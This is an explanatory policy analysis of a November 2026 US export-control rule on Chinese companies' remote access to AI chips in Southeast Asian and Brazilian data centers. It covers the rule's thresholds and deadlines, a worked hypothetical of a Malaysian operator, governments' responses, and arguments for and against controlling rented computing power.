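BIS will review applications under § 744.24 case by case, whereas it presumes denial when a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary wants to buy the most advanced chips. A Chinese company can therefore expect a refusal if its Malaysian subsidiary orders one B200 server, but a case-by-case review if a Malaysian operator wants to rent it a thousand such servers.

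BIS may have reasoned that rented chips are the lesser risk, since the operator keeps them and can end the customer's access. The standard also gives officials more freedom to approve one tenant and refuse another, or to attach conditions. Applicants have little basis for predicting these decisions because BIS has no record of decisions under the new section. The nearest model is the January 2026 rule on H200 sales to China, which requires exporters to name certain remote users and confirm that no military user can log in. BIS could reasonably ask data centers for the same.

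### The dates, and some errors about them

The rule took effect on November 19, 2026, when the Federal Register published it. EconoTimes reported on November 16 that the posted text left the publication date blank, although the Federal Register's display copy of the BIS rule gave the scheduled date. Readers who saw only the blank version could not tell when the deadlines would start, which may explain some of the mistakes in early coverage. The Associated Press reported that the rule took effect immediately, which was three days too early. Inquisitr wrongly treated the 90 days as a general delay, but only existing data centers had that time, and the rule already bound everyone else.

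Johnson (2026) made two other errors in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, an article for the news site CyberScoop. He placed the affected data centers in the countries under a US arms embargo, but those are where the customers have their headquarters. He also wrote that companies with pending or ongoing chip sales had 90 days to obtain licenses, but pending sales get no such period. Morrison Foerster mentions only a conditional 30-day allowance, until about December 19, for qualifying shipments already on their way.

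The 90 days apply to data centers that were supplying covered customers above the threshold before the rule was published. They have until about February 17, 2027, to obtain a license, not just apply for one. A 1995 executive order gives the government up to 90 days to decide an export license application or refer it to the president, so an operator that applied in mid-December could still be waiting in March, after the deadline.

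An operator that misses the deadline and carries on will, in BIS's words, "face future export restrictions". This threat is vague and milder than the penalties for an ordinary violation. BIS would presumably block or restrict further chip shipments to the operator. That would be serious for a business that has to replace its hardware every few years, but it would not shut down servers already installed. The choice of threat may also reflect doubts about how far BIS can regulate chips that arrived before the rule existed.

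The public can comment until January 19, 2027. BIS may revise the rule in response, but it doesn't have to do so before the February deadline, and operators have to comply with the current text in the meantime.

### A data center in Johor

Tebrau Cloud is a hypothetical Malaysian-owned company that runs a data center in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. In March 2026 it buys 160 servers, each with eight H200s, from a manufacturer in Taiwan. The shipment is a reexport of covered chips, but it needs no license because at that time the controls do not extend to Malaysia and Tebrau has no Chinese parent.

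By November, Tebrau has rented 60 servers to the Singaporean subsidiary of an AI developer in Shenzhen and another 60 to Malaysian and Japanese companies. The remaining 40 are idle. The subsidiary is a covered customer because of its parent, and the 480 chips it rents have a combined TPP of 7.6 million. This puts Tebrau below the threshold when the rule takes effect on November 19, so it can keep the contract without a license and the February deadline does not apply to it.

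In January 2027 a Singaporean reseller asks for the 40 idle servers. Tebrau asks who will use them, and the reseller names a video company headquartered in Hangzhou. Indirect access counts, so the 40 servers would add 5.1 million TPP and bring the Chinese total to 12.7 million. Tebrau could sign at once if the threshold applied to each customer separately, but its lawyers advise it to count the two customers together.

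They then ask what the video company wants the servers for. The exemption would apply if the company only wanted to recommend videos, but it also plans to train a chatbot and wants to switch all 40 servers between the two jobs. Tebrau cannot show that any particular server is exempt, so it counts them all.

Tebrau can either offer the video company 34 servers, which would keep the Chinese total at 94 servers and just under 12 million TPP, or apply for a license for all 40. The Taiwanese manufacturer is not involved, because it completed its sale ten months earlier without knowing about the video company. Putting the servers to the new use would be an in-country transfer by Tebrau.

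Tebrau applies through SNAP-R, BIS's online application system. The version of the EAR at CustomsMobile requires applicants to state the aggregate TPP of each item. Tebrau also explains who the two Chinese customers are, what they will run and how it will monitor them. Until BIS decides, Tebrau may not let its Chinese customers exceed the threshold, so it rents the video company 34 servers and leaves six idle.

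BIS then reviews the application, and normally consults the Defense, State and Energy departments. It could approve the extra six servers, perhaps on condition that Tebrau reports its Chinese customers' use and cuts off any military user. But every later delivery of covered chips to the building would then fall under § 744.24 for as long as the Chinese total stayed above 12 million TPP. If BIS refuses, the video company keeps its 34 servers, and Tebrau has to find a tenant from another country for the other six.

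## Licenses for chips sent to five countries, and how those governments responded

The second main part of the November rule requires a license for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them. If Tebrau Cloud, the hypothetical operator in Johor, had no Chinese tenants and ordered 50 more servers in 2027 for a Japanese bank, the shipment would still need a license. This part is meant to prevent the physical diversion of chips to China, whereas § 744.24 also covers chips that never leave the data center.

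The threshold of 12 million TPP does not apply to this requirement, so a single server can require a license. Morrison Foerster says the requirement covers shipments "to or within" the five countries, so a Malaysian company also needs a license to sell a used server to another Malaysian company. Servers already installed can keep running without a license, as long as the operator stays within the limits of § 744.24.

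The five join a longer list of countries to which chip exports need a license. When BIS deleted the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide license requirement, it restored the older requirement for arms-embargoed countries and two other groups, which include Saudi Arabia. The list can also grow quickly, because BIS lets the Secretary of Commerce add any country after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

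### Why these five

BIS gives one reason for all five countries. In the rule's summary, it says they "present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", and a few pages later it calls the risk "unacceptable". The second claim is stronger, since a higher-than-normal risk can still be acceptable. BIS cites no case or figure for any of the five countries in either passage.

Public evidence of diversion varies a good deal by country and is strongest for Singapore and Malaysia, because of the investigations into Megaspeed. In November the United States also put Megaspeed and six affiliates on its trade blacklist, which reflects a suspicion rather than a court's finding. According to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026), the affiliates are in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. The article lists PT Megaspeed International as Malaysian, but "PT" is the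 Indonesian abbreviation for a limited company, so that affiliate is probably in Indonesia.

Brazil is harder to explain. Chinese demand for computing has reached the country, where ByteDance's TikTok announced a very large data center in the state of Ceará in December 2025. That might be a reason to watch Brazil for remote access, but it is not evidence that anyone is smuggling chips out of the country, which is the risk BIS names.

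The 2025 draft that Commerce shelved covered only Malaysia and Thailand. Kaohoon International's *Washington Tightens Nvidia Shipment to Malaysia and Thailand to Curb China Access* reported that officials had not ruled out adding other countries. Singapore's absence from that draft is surprising in hindsight, because Commerce had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024. On November 12, 2026, four days before the rule's release, press reports mentioned seven countries. Either the list shrank at the last moment or the reports were wrong. A country that was narrowly left off could still be added without a new round of rulemaking.

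### The exemption for American companies

This part of the rule requires no license for chips going to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States. The seller's nationality does not matter. Nvidia needs a license to supply Tebrau, while a Taiwanese manufacturer can ship the same servers to a Google data center in Malaysia without one.

The exemption requires reports, but accounts differ on who must file them. Stan wrote that the exempt American companies must file monthly. Morrison Foerster says that the exporter, reexporter or transferor files the reports, which in the Google example would be the Taiwanese manufacturer. The law firm's account is more precise and probably correct. The two accounts agree when an American company ships its own servers, because it is then both exporter and recipient.

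The 2025 draft would have let companies from allied countries, as well as American ones, keep shipping without a license for several months after publication. The November exemption has no time limit, but it excludes companies from allied countries. A Japanese or British cloud company with a data center in Thailand now needs a license, while its American competitor does not.

Local operators are mainly disadvantaged by delay and uncertainty. If a bank in Kuala Lumpur wants a thousand chips by the spring, an American cloud company can order them at once, while a Malaysian one has to wait for a license decision that may take 90 days or more and cannot promise the bank that the license will be approved. Some local companies may instead lease their buildings and power to American cloud companies, which would bring in rent but let the Americans choose the customers.

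This is close to what Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted in 2025. He told lawmakers that allies could buy AI chips if an approved American operator ran the data center and an approved American cloud provider controlled the computing, according to Kaohoon International. The exemption makes this arrangement the easiest, though it does not forbid others.

The exemption has a sound enforcement rationale. BIS can investigate and punish an American parent company more easily than a private company in Johor, because the American company's executives, records and assets are within reach of US courts. But a company's headquarters is a crude guide to its conduct, and a Malaysian operator with a clean record cannot earn the same treatment under the exemption. The AI Diffusion Rule, by contrast, let allied cloud companies apply for approved status.

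American companies still have to comply with § 744.24. Oracle, for example, which has been expanding quickly in Malaysia, can bring chips into the country without a license unless they are for a data center that supplies Chinese companies above the threshold.

### Foundries and packagers

A Chinese company that cannot buy or rent Nvidia's chips could design its own and pay a foreign factory to make them, as most chip designers do. A foundry such as Taiwan's TSMC prints the circuits on silicon, and a packager encloses the silicon and connects it to the rest of the product. A foundry may have trouble telling what a design is for, because the same production line can make advanced chips for cars and for AI servers.

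The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) reversed the burden of proof in the last days of the Biden administration. BIS presumes that certain advanced logic chips fall under 3A090 and are meant for data centers, so the foundry or packager needs a license to send them to a restricted customer unless it can overcome the presumption. An April 2026 notice (BIS, 2026) summarized three ways to do so, which rely on BIS-approved designers, BIS-approved packagers, or designers that meet set criteria and count as "authorized".

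The November rule narrows these options for designers that are neither approved nor authorized. The remaining options depend on where the designer is located or where its ultimate parent is headquartered. BIS says it aimed the change at designers in places that need a license for advanced chips, a group that now includes the five countries. A Singaporean startup designing a chip for an ordinary consumer product may therefore find it harder to have it made in Taiwan, even if the startup has no connection with China.

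### Penalties for countries that tolerate evasion

BIS also warns governments that Commerce will monitor "for countries that tolerate evasion" of the rule. Commerce may restrict imports from those countries, require new licenses for advanced chips, or downgrade their status in the export control system. It may also temporarily ban exports to the foreign companies involved or put them on the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign parties that need a license to receive American goods.

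The summary does not define tolerating evasion. The term could cover a government that protects smugglers or one that merely has too few customs officers. The difference matters to Malaysia, which already needs licenses for advanced chips and has far more to lose from import restrictions. The News International put Malaysia's semiconductor trade with the United States at RM233 billion (more than $50 billion). For a country outside the five, the more likely penalty is being added to the list, which gives countries such as Vietnam and India a reason to be careful about welcoming Chinese tenants who leave Johor.

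### Malaysia

Malaysia has the most at stake and has responded at greatest length. It has attracted nearly $100 billion of data center investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026), and the government has approved 117 data center projects. EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026) relayed a local report that shares in MN Holdings, an engineering contractor that builds power infrastructure, fell by as much as 19% during trading on November 17, immediately after the rule. Investors seem to have feared that companies would build fewer data centers, although a fall within one day is weak evidence of the long-term effect.

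The trade ministry had set out Malaysia's general position on the Friday before the rule, when attention was on Megaspeed. In a statement that Tang quoted, it said that Malaysia welcomed data centers but would "not allow itself to be used to get around export controls". On November 18, Trade Minister Johari Abdul Ghani said that operators should comply with the new restrictions. He was speaking in Shenzhen, where many of the Chinese companies affected by the rule are based.

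Johari also wanted Washington to clarify the licensing requirements and how the rule treated data center services for third parties, according to The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026). Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reported that he planned to notify the 117 projects once Washington had officially communicated the requirements. The rule took effect the next day and applied to operators whether or not anyone had notified them. That day, The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026) carried a call for more guidance and support for companies.

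Malaysian law restricts the diversion of American AI chips to China but does little to stop Chinese customers from renting them in Malaysia. Since July 2025 the trade ministry has required a permit to export high-performance American AI chips from Malaysia or to move them through the country. A company that ships servers onward to China without a permit breaks Malaysian law as well as American law. The permit requirement does not apply to renting servers to a Chinese customer, because nothing is shipped. On November 19 a deputy minister told parliament that the government would review chip shipments for illegal reexports, with help from customs and enforcement agencies (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*).

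By December 1 Johari was more openly frustrated. The News International reported that he complained to parliament that Washington wanted Malaysia to enforce the rules without telling it which companies were bringing the chips in. He said Malaysia had asked the United States for a list of the importers, which it could use to track the chips in a public registry and check that nobody sent them on to restricted markets. The complaint is fair, but part of the problem is Malaysia's own system, which requires a permit to export the chips but apparently keeps no complete record of who imports them. BIS will soon know much more about the buyers from license applications and reports on exempt shipments. US law generally keeps license applications confidential, but it lets officials release information when they judge that to be in the national interest.

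The government has already ordered operators not to host the seven blacklisted Megaspeed companies, lease capacity to them or do any other business with them.

The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reported that, on the same day, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said Malaysia would accept an American condition that chips made there by US companies be exported only to the United States. He said it would not accept a similar condition for companies from other countries, or any term that stopped Chinese companies from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets. He had told President Trump this at a meeting in Manila. Anwar had concerns about the new restrictions but stressed how much Malaysia needed American investment, such as a $15 billion Google project.

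Neither condition matches the November rule as BIS summarizes it. The five-country requirement covers chips entering Malaysia, but Anwar was talking about chips leaving it, and BIS does not bar Chinese companies from investing there. He also mentioned talks with the US Trade Representative, so he may have been describing a separate trade negotiation or conflating the two. His remarks are therefore a poor guide to how Malaysia will treat remote access. They do show that he is generally willing to accept American conditions on American companies but does not want Malaysia to choose between American and Chinese investors.

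### Singapore

Singapore's response was shorter and more guarded. In a statement dated November 16, a government spokesperson called the country "a trusted international business hub, underpinned by a strong rule of law". *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) also quotes the spokesperson as saying that Singapore does "not condone" companies that use their links with it to break other countries' laws. The next morning, two ministries said in a joint statement that they were studying the details, according to AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026). The government was also in contact with US authorities about the measure.

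Singapore says it does not condone evasion of US export controls, but this does not commit it to enforcing them. Ministers explained in 2025 that Singapore enforces export controls agreed among many countries but has no legal duty to enforce those that one country adopts alone. Its Megaspeed inquiry is based on Singaporean customs law.

Singapore had more than 1.4 gigawatts of data center capacity in 2024, which is large for such a small country, but it matters at least as much as a place where companies buy chips for use elsewhere. The government told parliament in early 2025 that Nvidia's physical deliveries to Singapore made up less than 1% of the company's revenue, although Nvidia billed a far larger share of its sales there. A license for chips sent to Singapore does not cover a server that a Singaporean company pays for and has delivered to another country. A server delivered to Malaysia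 falls under the Malaysian license requirement, and one delivered outside the controlled countries may need no license.

### Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil

No official statement on the rule from Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil was found. Early coverage focused on Malaysia and Singapore, so the other three governments may well have responded without attracting much attention abroad.

Thailand has a clear interest in the exemption because Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services had all announced investments there by the time of the 2025 draft. These companies can keep importing chips without the license that the five-country requirement imposes on their Thai competitors.

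## The case for controlling rented computing power

Supporters of the November rule argue that the United States controls AI chips to limit how much computing power Chinese companies have, and that the chips' ownership and location matter only because they affect that amount. A rented chip trains a model as well as an owned one, so a control that covers only ownership still lets Chinese companies rent the computing power it is meant to deny them.

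The history of the controls supports this account of their purpose. When BIS tightened them in 2023, it cited what models trained on the chips could do, and the EAR identify the controlled chips by their computing power. Morrison Foerster describes the aim since 2022 as limiting Chinese companies' ability "to obtain the compute needed to develop and deploy frontier AI models".

Renting also suits training, the work that matters most here. A training run lasts for weeks, so it makes no difference if commands from Shenzhen take a fraction of a second longer to reach servers in Johor.

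BIS makes the same point when it calls the new control an extension of the older one, which required a license if a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary bought a server. Unlike a renter, an owner can ship the server to Shenzhen, so the older control also guarded against smuggling. Someone could therefore consistently support it and oppose the new one. But if the concern is what Chinese companies can compute, the distinction between buying and renting is hard to defend.

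Members of both parties in Congress have made this argument. Tang reported that Michael Lawler, a New York Republican who sponsored the Remote Access Security Act, said China could "access our tech through the cloud", which gave it "a real tool to sidestep" the controls. *Moolenaar’s bipartisan bill would protect U.S. export controls for AI chips* (Ripon Advance, 2026) quotes Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, objecting to adversaries "simply renting what they can't buy". The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, called the cloud "a largely unregulated channel" through which China gets computing power without possessing chips.

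### What the House committee found

The fullest statement of the case comes from a 2026 report by the House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, published before the rule. The report examined how Chinese companies obtain chipmaking equipment, chips and AI models. It separated what China "can buy" from what it "must steal", and put cloud computing in the first group because renting it was legal.

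The committee found that Chinese companies trained their most advanced models on American chips in offshore data centers and used Chinese chips mostly for lighter work, such as running finished models. It cited reports that Alibaba was training its latest Qwen models in Southeast Asia. If the committee is right, renting gave Chinese companies computing power for the task at which China's own chips are weakest. The committee described Huawei's Ascend 910C as roughly equal to Nvidia's older H100 and cited an American estimate that Huawei could make at most 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025.

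The committee concluded that China "could not field a competitive AI industry" without four things: imported chipmaking equipment, access to restricted chips through foreign cloud services, imported high-bandwidth memory, and capabilities taken from American models. This conclusion does not isolate the effect of renting computing power. China might remain competitive after losing one of the four, particularly since the committee also observed that companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot had adapted to the shortage of computing power by building models that need less of it.

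The committee also objected in the report that every H200 sold to China uses parts that American and allied companies need, because factories can package only a limited number of advanced chips and memory is in short supply. The same reasoning applies to renting, since no American company can use a Blackwell server in Malaysia while a Chinese company is renting it. The argument would weaken if supply caught up with demand.

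### Weapons and the lead in AI

Supporters give two reasons for limiting Chinese computing power, and often don't distinguish between them. One is that China's military and intelligence services would use the models built with it. The other is that the United States should stay ahead of China in AI, whatever the models are for.

BIS relies on the military reason, warning in the rule's preamble that advanced models could help develop "more effective weapons of mass destruction" and conventional weapons. It also lists cyber-espionage, cyber-disruption, "algorithmic theft" and "weaponized disinformation". Some of these activities depend more on running a model at scale than on training a new one, which helps explain why BIS restricts computing for both.

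A commercial company could train a general-purpose model on ordinary data on a server in Johor and download the weights. The Chinese military could then adapt the model at home, which would take far less computing than the original training. This danger is more plausible than a military unit uploading secret data to the server, which is unlikely. BIS presents the danger as a possibility, describing the models as "capable of supporting" military and intelligence work. The Carnegie Endowment's example of remote access, by contrast, is civilian. It cites a Wall Street Journal report that INF Tech, a Shanghai startup, used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center for financial and scientific applications.

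The military argument alone might justify a narrower rule aimed at companies that work with the Chinese armed forces. Supporters can answer that American officials cannot reliably tell which companies do so now or will later. China's 2017 intelligence law also obliges companies to assist state intelligence work, so a developer with no military customers now could not easily refuse a later request.

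The argument about keeping a lead does not depend on military use, because a better Chinese chatbot or coding tool narrows the gap even if no soldier uses it. John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, used both arguments when he welcomed the rule. He said it would keep chips "out of ill-intentioned hands" and "help protect America's lead in the AI race", according to the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

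In a critique of the January 2026 rule on chip sales to China, the Council on Foreign Relations weighed "modest commercial gains" for a few chip companies against the risks of strengthening China's military AI, losing American technological leadership, and exposing other American technology companies to stronger Chinese competition. Most of this also applies to renting chips. The exception is the think tank's fear that China would build the world's largest data centers with the chips it bought, because chips that Chinese companies rent in Malaysia do not add to China's own stock.

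The House committee quoted Wei Shaojun, vice chairman of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, on why China buys foreign chips: "The purpose of importing is to catch up better." Those who want to preserve an American lead see this as a reason to restrict the chips until China can make its own. China can also use rented chips to catch up while it builds its industry.

The military argument and the argument about the US lead in AI lead to different rules. The November rule covers every company headquartered in China, including those with purely commercial aims, so it fits the argument about the lead better. The exemption for recommendation systems fits the military argument better, because these systems earn Chinese technology companies much of the money they spend on AI. A government concerned only with the lead would have little reason to exempt them.

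### Whether providers would keep watch

A cloud provider can monitor its customers and cut them off, which may make renting out computing power seem safer than selling chips. Supporters of the rule reply that the ability to monitor customers offers little protection unless providers are required to use it.

Moolenaar and Gottheimer introduced the Cloud Security Act on June 26, 2026 (Office of Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole*, 2026). The bill would require American cloud companies to identify their customers and determine whether certain foreign entities were training AI models in data centers in the United States. The Select Committee on the CCP describes the aim as helping providers "flag suspicious behavior and report misuse" (*Moolenaar, Gottheimer Lead Bipartisan Legislation To Close Loophole*, 2026). Gottheimer added that companies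 needed "legal clarity" to report such customers, which suggests that some providers may have hesitated to share what they knew.

The reply is slightly overstated, because BIS's May 2025 warning already covered models for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction, and its January 2026 rule on H200 sales dealt with remote users. But for an ordinary commercial customer in a third country, the provider had no general duty to find out what the customer was training. It also had a financial reason not to ask, since it earned money for every hour the chips were in use and would lose that income if it cut the customer off.

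Anyone who relied on providers to watch Chinese tenants in Southeast Asia was relying partly on Megaspeed, a company that American officials now suspect of diverting chips to China.

Cutting off access also works only in advance. If a provider discovers after two months that a customer has trained a dangerous model, it can close the account, but the customer may already have downloaded the weights, and the provider cannot take them back. Seizing a chip at least prevents it from being used to train the next model.

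The November rule requires customer checks, which partly answers this objection, but a provider that knows who its customer is may still not know what the customer is computing. The advantages of renting are therefore a better argument for licensing it than for leaving it alone, because a license lets BIS require the monitoring that makes renting safer.

### The view that the rule is too weak

In the first weeks after the final rule was issued, no leading supporter of controls seems to have attacked it as too weak. Moolenaar called it "an important step". But the rule falls well short of what his committee had recommended under the heading "Prohibit Chinese entities from having cloud access".

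The committee wanted Congress to direct BIS to require a license for cloud access to controlled AI chips. For chips abroad, BIS would continue to use end-use controls. For providers in the United States, it would restrict what Americans may do for foreign customers, a type of control that can apply even when no product leaves the country. The committee did not propose a minimum amount of computing or any exempt uses.

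The threshold of 12 million TPP is the most obvious difference. BIS says it wants to prevent the use of chips "at a computing power level" sufficient for training or running advanced models, which explains why there is a threshold but not why it is 12 million. The committee had already criticized a similar limit in the rules for chip factories, arguing that a Chinese designer could "intentionally stay just below the transistor threshold" and still have powerful AI chips made abroad. A Chinese developer could similarly stay below the TPP threshold by dividing its rentals among unrelated operators.

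The threshold, though, is less than half of what the AI Diffusion Rule's exception for small orders would have let one buyer import in a year. INF Tech's 2,300 chips would come to about seven times the threshold if they were B200s. The large deployments that alarmed Congress would therefore exceed the threshold, as long as a single operator provided them.

A stricter threshold would also achieve little if BIS approved most applications. BIS will review data center applications case by case, the same standard it adopted for H200 sales to China. The committee objected to that standard for the H200, citing reports that more than 400,000 chips could reach leading Chinese AI companies as a result. The H200 sales show that a license requirement does not always lead to a refusal, but the president publicly backed them, so they are an uncertain guide to how BIS will treat rented Blackwells.

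BIS exempts recommendation systems on the grounds that they pose less of a threat. A critic could reply that BIS's own list of dangers includes disinformation. In 2024 Congress passed a law to force ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, partly because lawmakers feared that Beijing could manipulate what the app showed its users. BIS's reason is more convincing for online shops than for social media.

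BIS does not explain why it chose a 90-day deadline for existing data centers. An immediate cutoff would have given operators no chance to apply, and could have left them in breach of contracts that were lawful when signed. But 90 days is also enough time for large training runs. The committee cited a report that ByteDance was using about 36,000 B200s in Malaysia. At full speed, that many chips could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about 14 days. At 40% of full speed, a more realistic rate, they would need 36 days. A company with such a cluster could therefore complete two runs of that size before the deadline, and the prospect of losing access gives it a reason to start early.

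The gap for data centers in the United States is harder to justify on security grounds. Moolenaar said in June that China was "actively trying to get backdoor access to U.S. data centers". In its press release, BIS described the rule's target as "data centers in third countries", which explains the gap but doesn't show that the risk is smaller in the United States. Data centers there are easier to inspect, but the Cloud Security Act would be largely unnecessary if American providers already had to identify and report these customers. The bill would require providers to check and report customers, which is milder than the license requirement the committee recommended.

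The committee also wanted controls to cover the models that run on the chips. A Chinese company can query a Western model over a network through an application programming interface (API). The committee proposed treating remote access to "controlled compute or model capability" as equivalent to an export. It is unclear whether the November rule's phrase "indirect access" covers a Chinese company that queries a model in Johor, although the chips there would be computing on its behalf. If the model runs in Virginia, § 744.24 does not require a license, and the developer decides whether to serve the company.

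## The case against the controls

Critics can accept that a rented chip computes as well as an owned one and still oppose the November rule. Some object to its cost to American suppliers and their customers. Others expect it to strengthen Huawei, or think a narrower rule would remove most of the danger.

### What the rule costs suppliers

The controls first hurt companies that had built data centers for Chinese tenants. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman 2026), an article for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, collected reports that these companies were trying to sell their Nvidia chips and that banks had paused loans for related projects. Dell and Supermicro had reportedly told customers in Southeast Asia that they could not ship servers already on order. According to the Korean outlet Chosun Biz, Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to halt AI server shipments to all four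 Southeast Asian countries that now need licenses.

According to an online summary, AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), the research firm put the AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule at $12.58 billion. That total includes both lost business and business that may resume once BIS grants licenses. Still, individual operators have large sums at stake. Six months before the rule, Tan (2026) wrote in the Carnegie Endowment article *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* that Chinese customers had reserved much of Southeast Asia's new capacity for five to seven years. Japanese companies are also exposed. One agreed in December 2025 to rent 15,000 B200s to Tencent for $1.2 billion.

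Operators signed these contracts when American law allowed them. *AI: Threading the US/China Needle, Without Jensen* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post from the day after the release, called the Malaysian rental route "a system the US government chose, and for good reasons". On this view, the government is making private investors pay for a change in its own policy. The 90-day period for existing data centers gives operators time to apply for a license, but not to recover the cost of a building.

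Suppliers have also gone further than the rule requires. Sellers of Nvidia chips have reportedly told neoclouds, companies that mainly rent out AI computing, that they will not supply them if any of the capacity goes to Chinese companies (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*, relaying a CNBC report of November 26). The rule allows up to 12 million TPP without a license and more with one. But a seller that knows its chips are going to a data center above the threshold is liable, and checking every tenant costs more than refusing all Chinese ones. The commercial harm is therefore likely to exceed any estimate based on the rule's text alone.

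No major trade group seems to have published a detailed objection to the rule by early December, although the comment period runs until January 19. Tan reported that industry groups were resisting the Remote Access Security Act before the rule because it would give the government sweeping power over a service that crosses borders. Tan also expected cloud providers to do most of the user vetting, which would raise their costs and reduce their revenue. Morrison Foerster wrote on November 19 that parts of the rule "will have major implications for a broad set of industries".

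Supporters can reply that Nvidia, the largest American supplier, is doing well. Its revenue more than doubled to $115.84 billion in its third quarter, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia delivers strong results as investors weigh post-Huang future* (2026). On November 17, the day after BIS released the rule, Nvidia forecast about $130 billion for the next quarter, assuming no sales of data center chips to China. That assumption doesn't settle whether the rule will hurt Nvidia, because it doesn't exclude sales to a Malaysian operator with Chinese tenants. But the forecast exceeded analysts' expectations, and Nvidia's shares rose.

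Operators can sell or rent the chips they bought for Chinese tenants to other customers. Thousands of B300s, a later Blackwell chip, have come up for sale since the rule took effect, and Stan reported that Asian data centers were seeking American customers. Rental prices for the B300 had fallen by about 7% in a month. The drop hurts operators but saves their customers money, and the rule may not be the only cause. Nvidia had already said that it would not supply customers that rented more than half their chips to Chinese companies. On November 7, nine days before the rule, Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, reported that this policy had alarmed foreign cloud providers and quoted the reaction "It will definitely hurt business".

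Critics also worry that foreign data centers will eventually stop buying American chips. If a Malaysian operator has to wait months for a license to serve a Japanese bank, a Chinese supplier with no such requirement becomes more attractive. Tan takes this seriously because Southeast Asia's market for leased data center space should grow 42% faster than the rest of the world's over the next five to seven years, and a region that adopts Chinese chips may also adopt Chinese technical standards. For now, operators have few alternatives because Chinese suppliers have a severe shortage of AI chips to export. BIS also warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend chips could violate the EAR, so an operator with American customers or lenders would take a legal risk by using them.

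### Dependence on Nvidia, or demand for Huawei

Jensen Huang is the best-known advocate of the strategic objection. He was back as Nvidia's chief executive by early December, although the company's chair had said on November 17 that the board did not intend to reinstate him. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026) reports his argument that licensed access to the Chinese market preserves American influence and that restrictions could help Huawei build a protected market. He was defending sales, but the argument applies more strongly to renting because the renter never owns the chip.

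The influence works largely through software. Developers on Nvidia's chips write their programs with CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and have spent years tuning their code for it. Switching to Huawei's chips means rewriting and retuning much of that code, which few companies will do while they can rent better chips. If Alibaba and ByteDance had to train their largest models on Huawei's chips, their engineers would find and help fix the faults that now make those chips unattractive, and their money would pay for the next generation.

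Renting computing power from a rival also makes China vulnerable. Tan describes cloud controls as a way to quickly curtail China's AI capacity if it became more threatening, but says the administration can use them "only once". Using them in 2026 gives Chinese companies time to find substitutes before any crisis. The Biden administration held back from using them, as did the Trump administration until November, and Tan sees a logic in that.

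Several facts weaken this argument. The Chinese government was promoting Huawei long before the November rule. It has required technology companies to use more Chinese chips, responded coolly to the offer of H200s and reportedly considered restricting chip imports itself. Huawei would therefore have a partly protected market whatever the US did. Chinese companies also run many of their finished models on Chinese chips already, as the House committee found, so their engineers have to write software for both Chinese and American chips. New demand helps Huawei only to the extent that it can make more chips.

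The threat to cut off access is also weaker than it seems. Cutting off access would stop the next training run, but China would keep every model its companies had already trained. The administration still has leverage under the rule, which creates a licensing system rather than a ban, because BIS can approve more or fewer applications as relations change. Tan sets out the opposite case, that Chinese companies will want licensed purchases more if they can't rent chips instead, which gives Washington more to bargain with. But licensing cannot easily reverse a company's decision to rebuild its software around Huawei's chips.

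Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, disagrees and says the United States should not sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them. Both executives have a commercial interest, because Nvidia earns money when Chinese companies use its chips and Anthropic competes with the models those companies train.

Another objection is that restricting access could deprive the United States of intelligence. US law lets the government collect information from American cloud providers about foreigners abroad, and a Chinese developer that rents servers from one may reveal its progress. Tan considers the value of this intelligence an open question and says Congress should evaluate it before closing off access. The objection is stronger against a general ban than against the November rule, which leaves data centers in the United States open to Chinese customers. Tan suspects that Chinese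 companies have preferred data centers in third countries because American agencies can see more in the United States. If the rule moves some of these companies to US data centers, the agencies may learn more than before.

### Restricting American AI while promoting it

The administration has its own program for spreading American technology. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the government to promote exports of the "American AI technology stack", meaning everything from chips to applications. The resulting American AI Exports Program entered a new phase on March 16, 2026, according to Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026). Commerce invited groups of companies, led by American industry, to submit proposals over 90 days from April 1. A group could offer a standing package of hardware, data storage, models, security and applications, or form for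 a single foreign deal and supply only what that deal needed. The Secretary of Commerce selects the groups in consultation with State, Energy and other departments.

Three days before the announcement, the administration had withdrawn its proposal for worldwide chip licensing. A White House official told Axios that the proposal did not reflect the administration's direction "on encouraging export of the American AI stack". Eight months later, the administration issued the November rule. BIS said in its press release that the United States was committed to "the global adoption of American technology for legitimate commercial purposes" while keeping sensitive technology from threatening national security.

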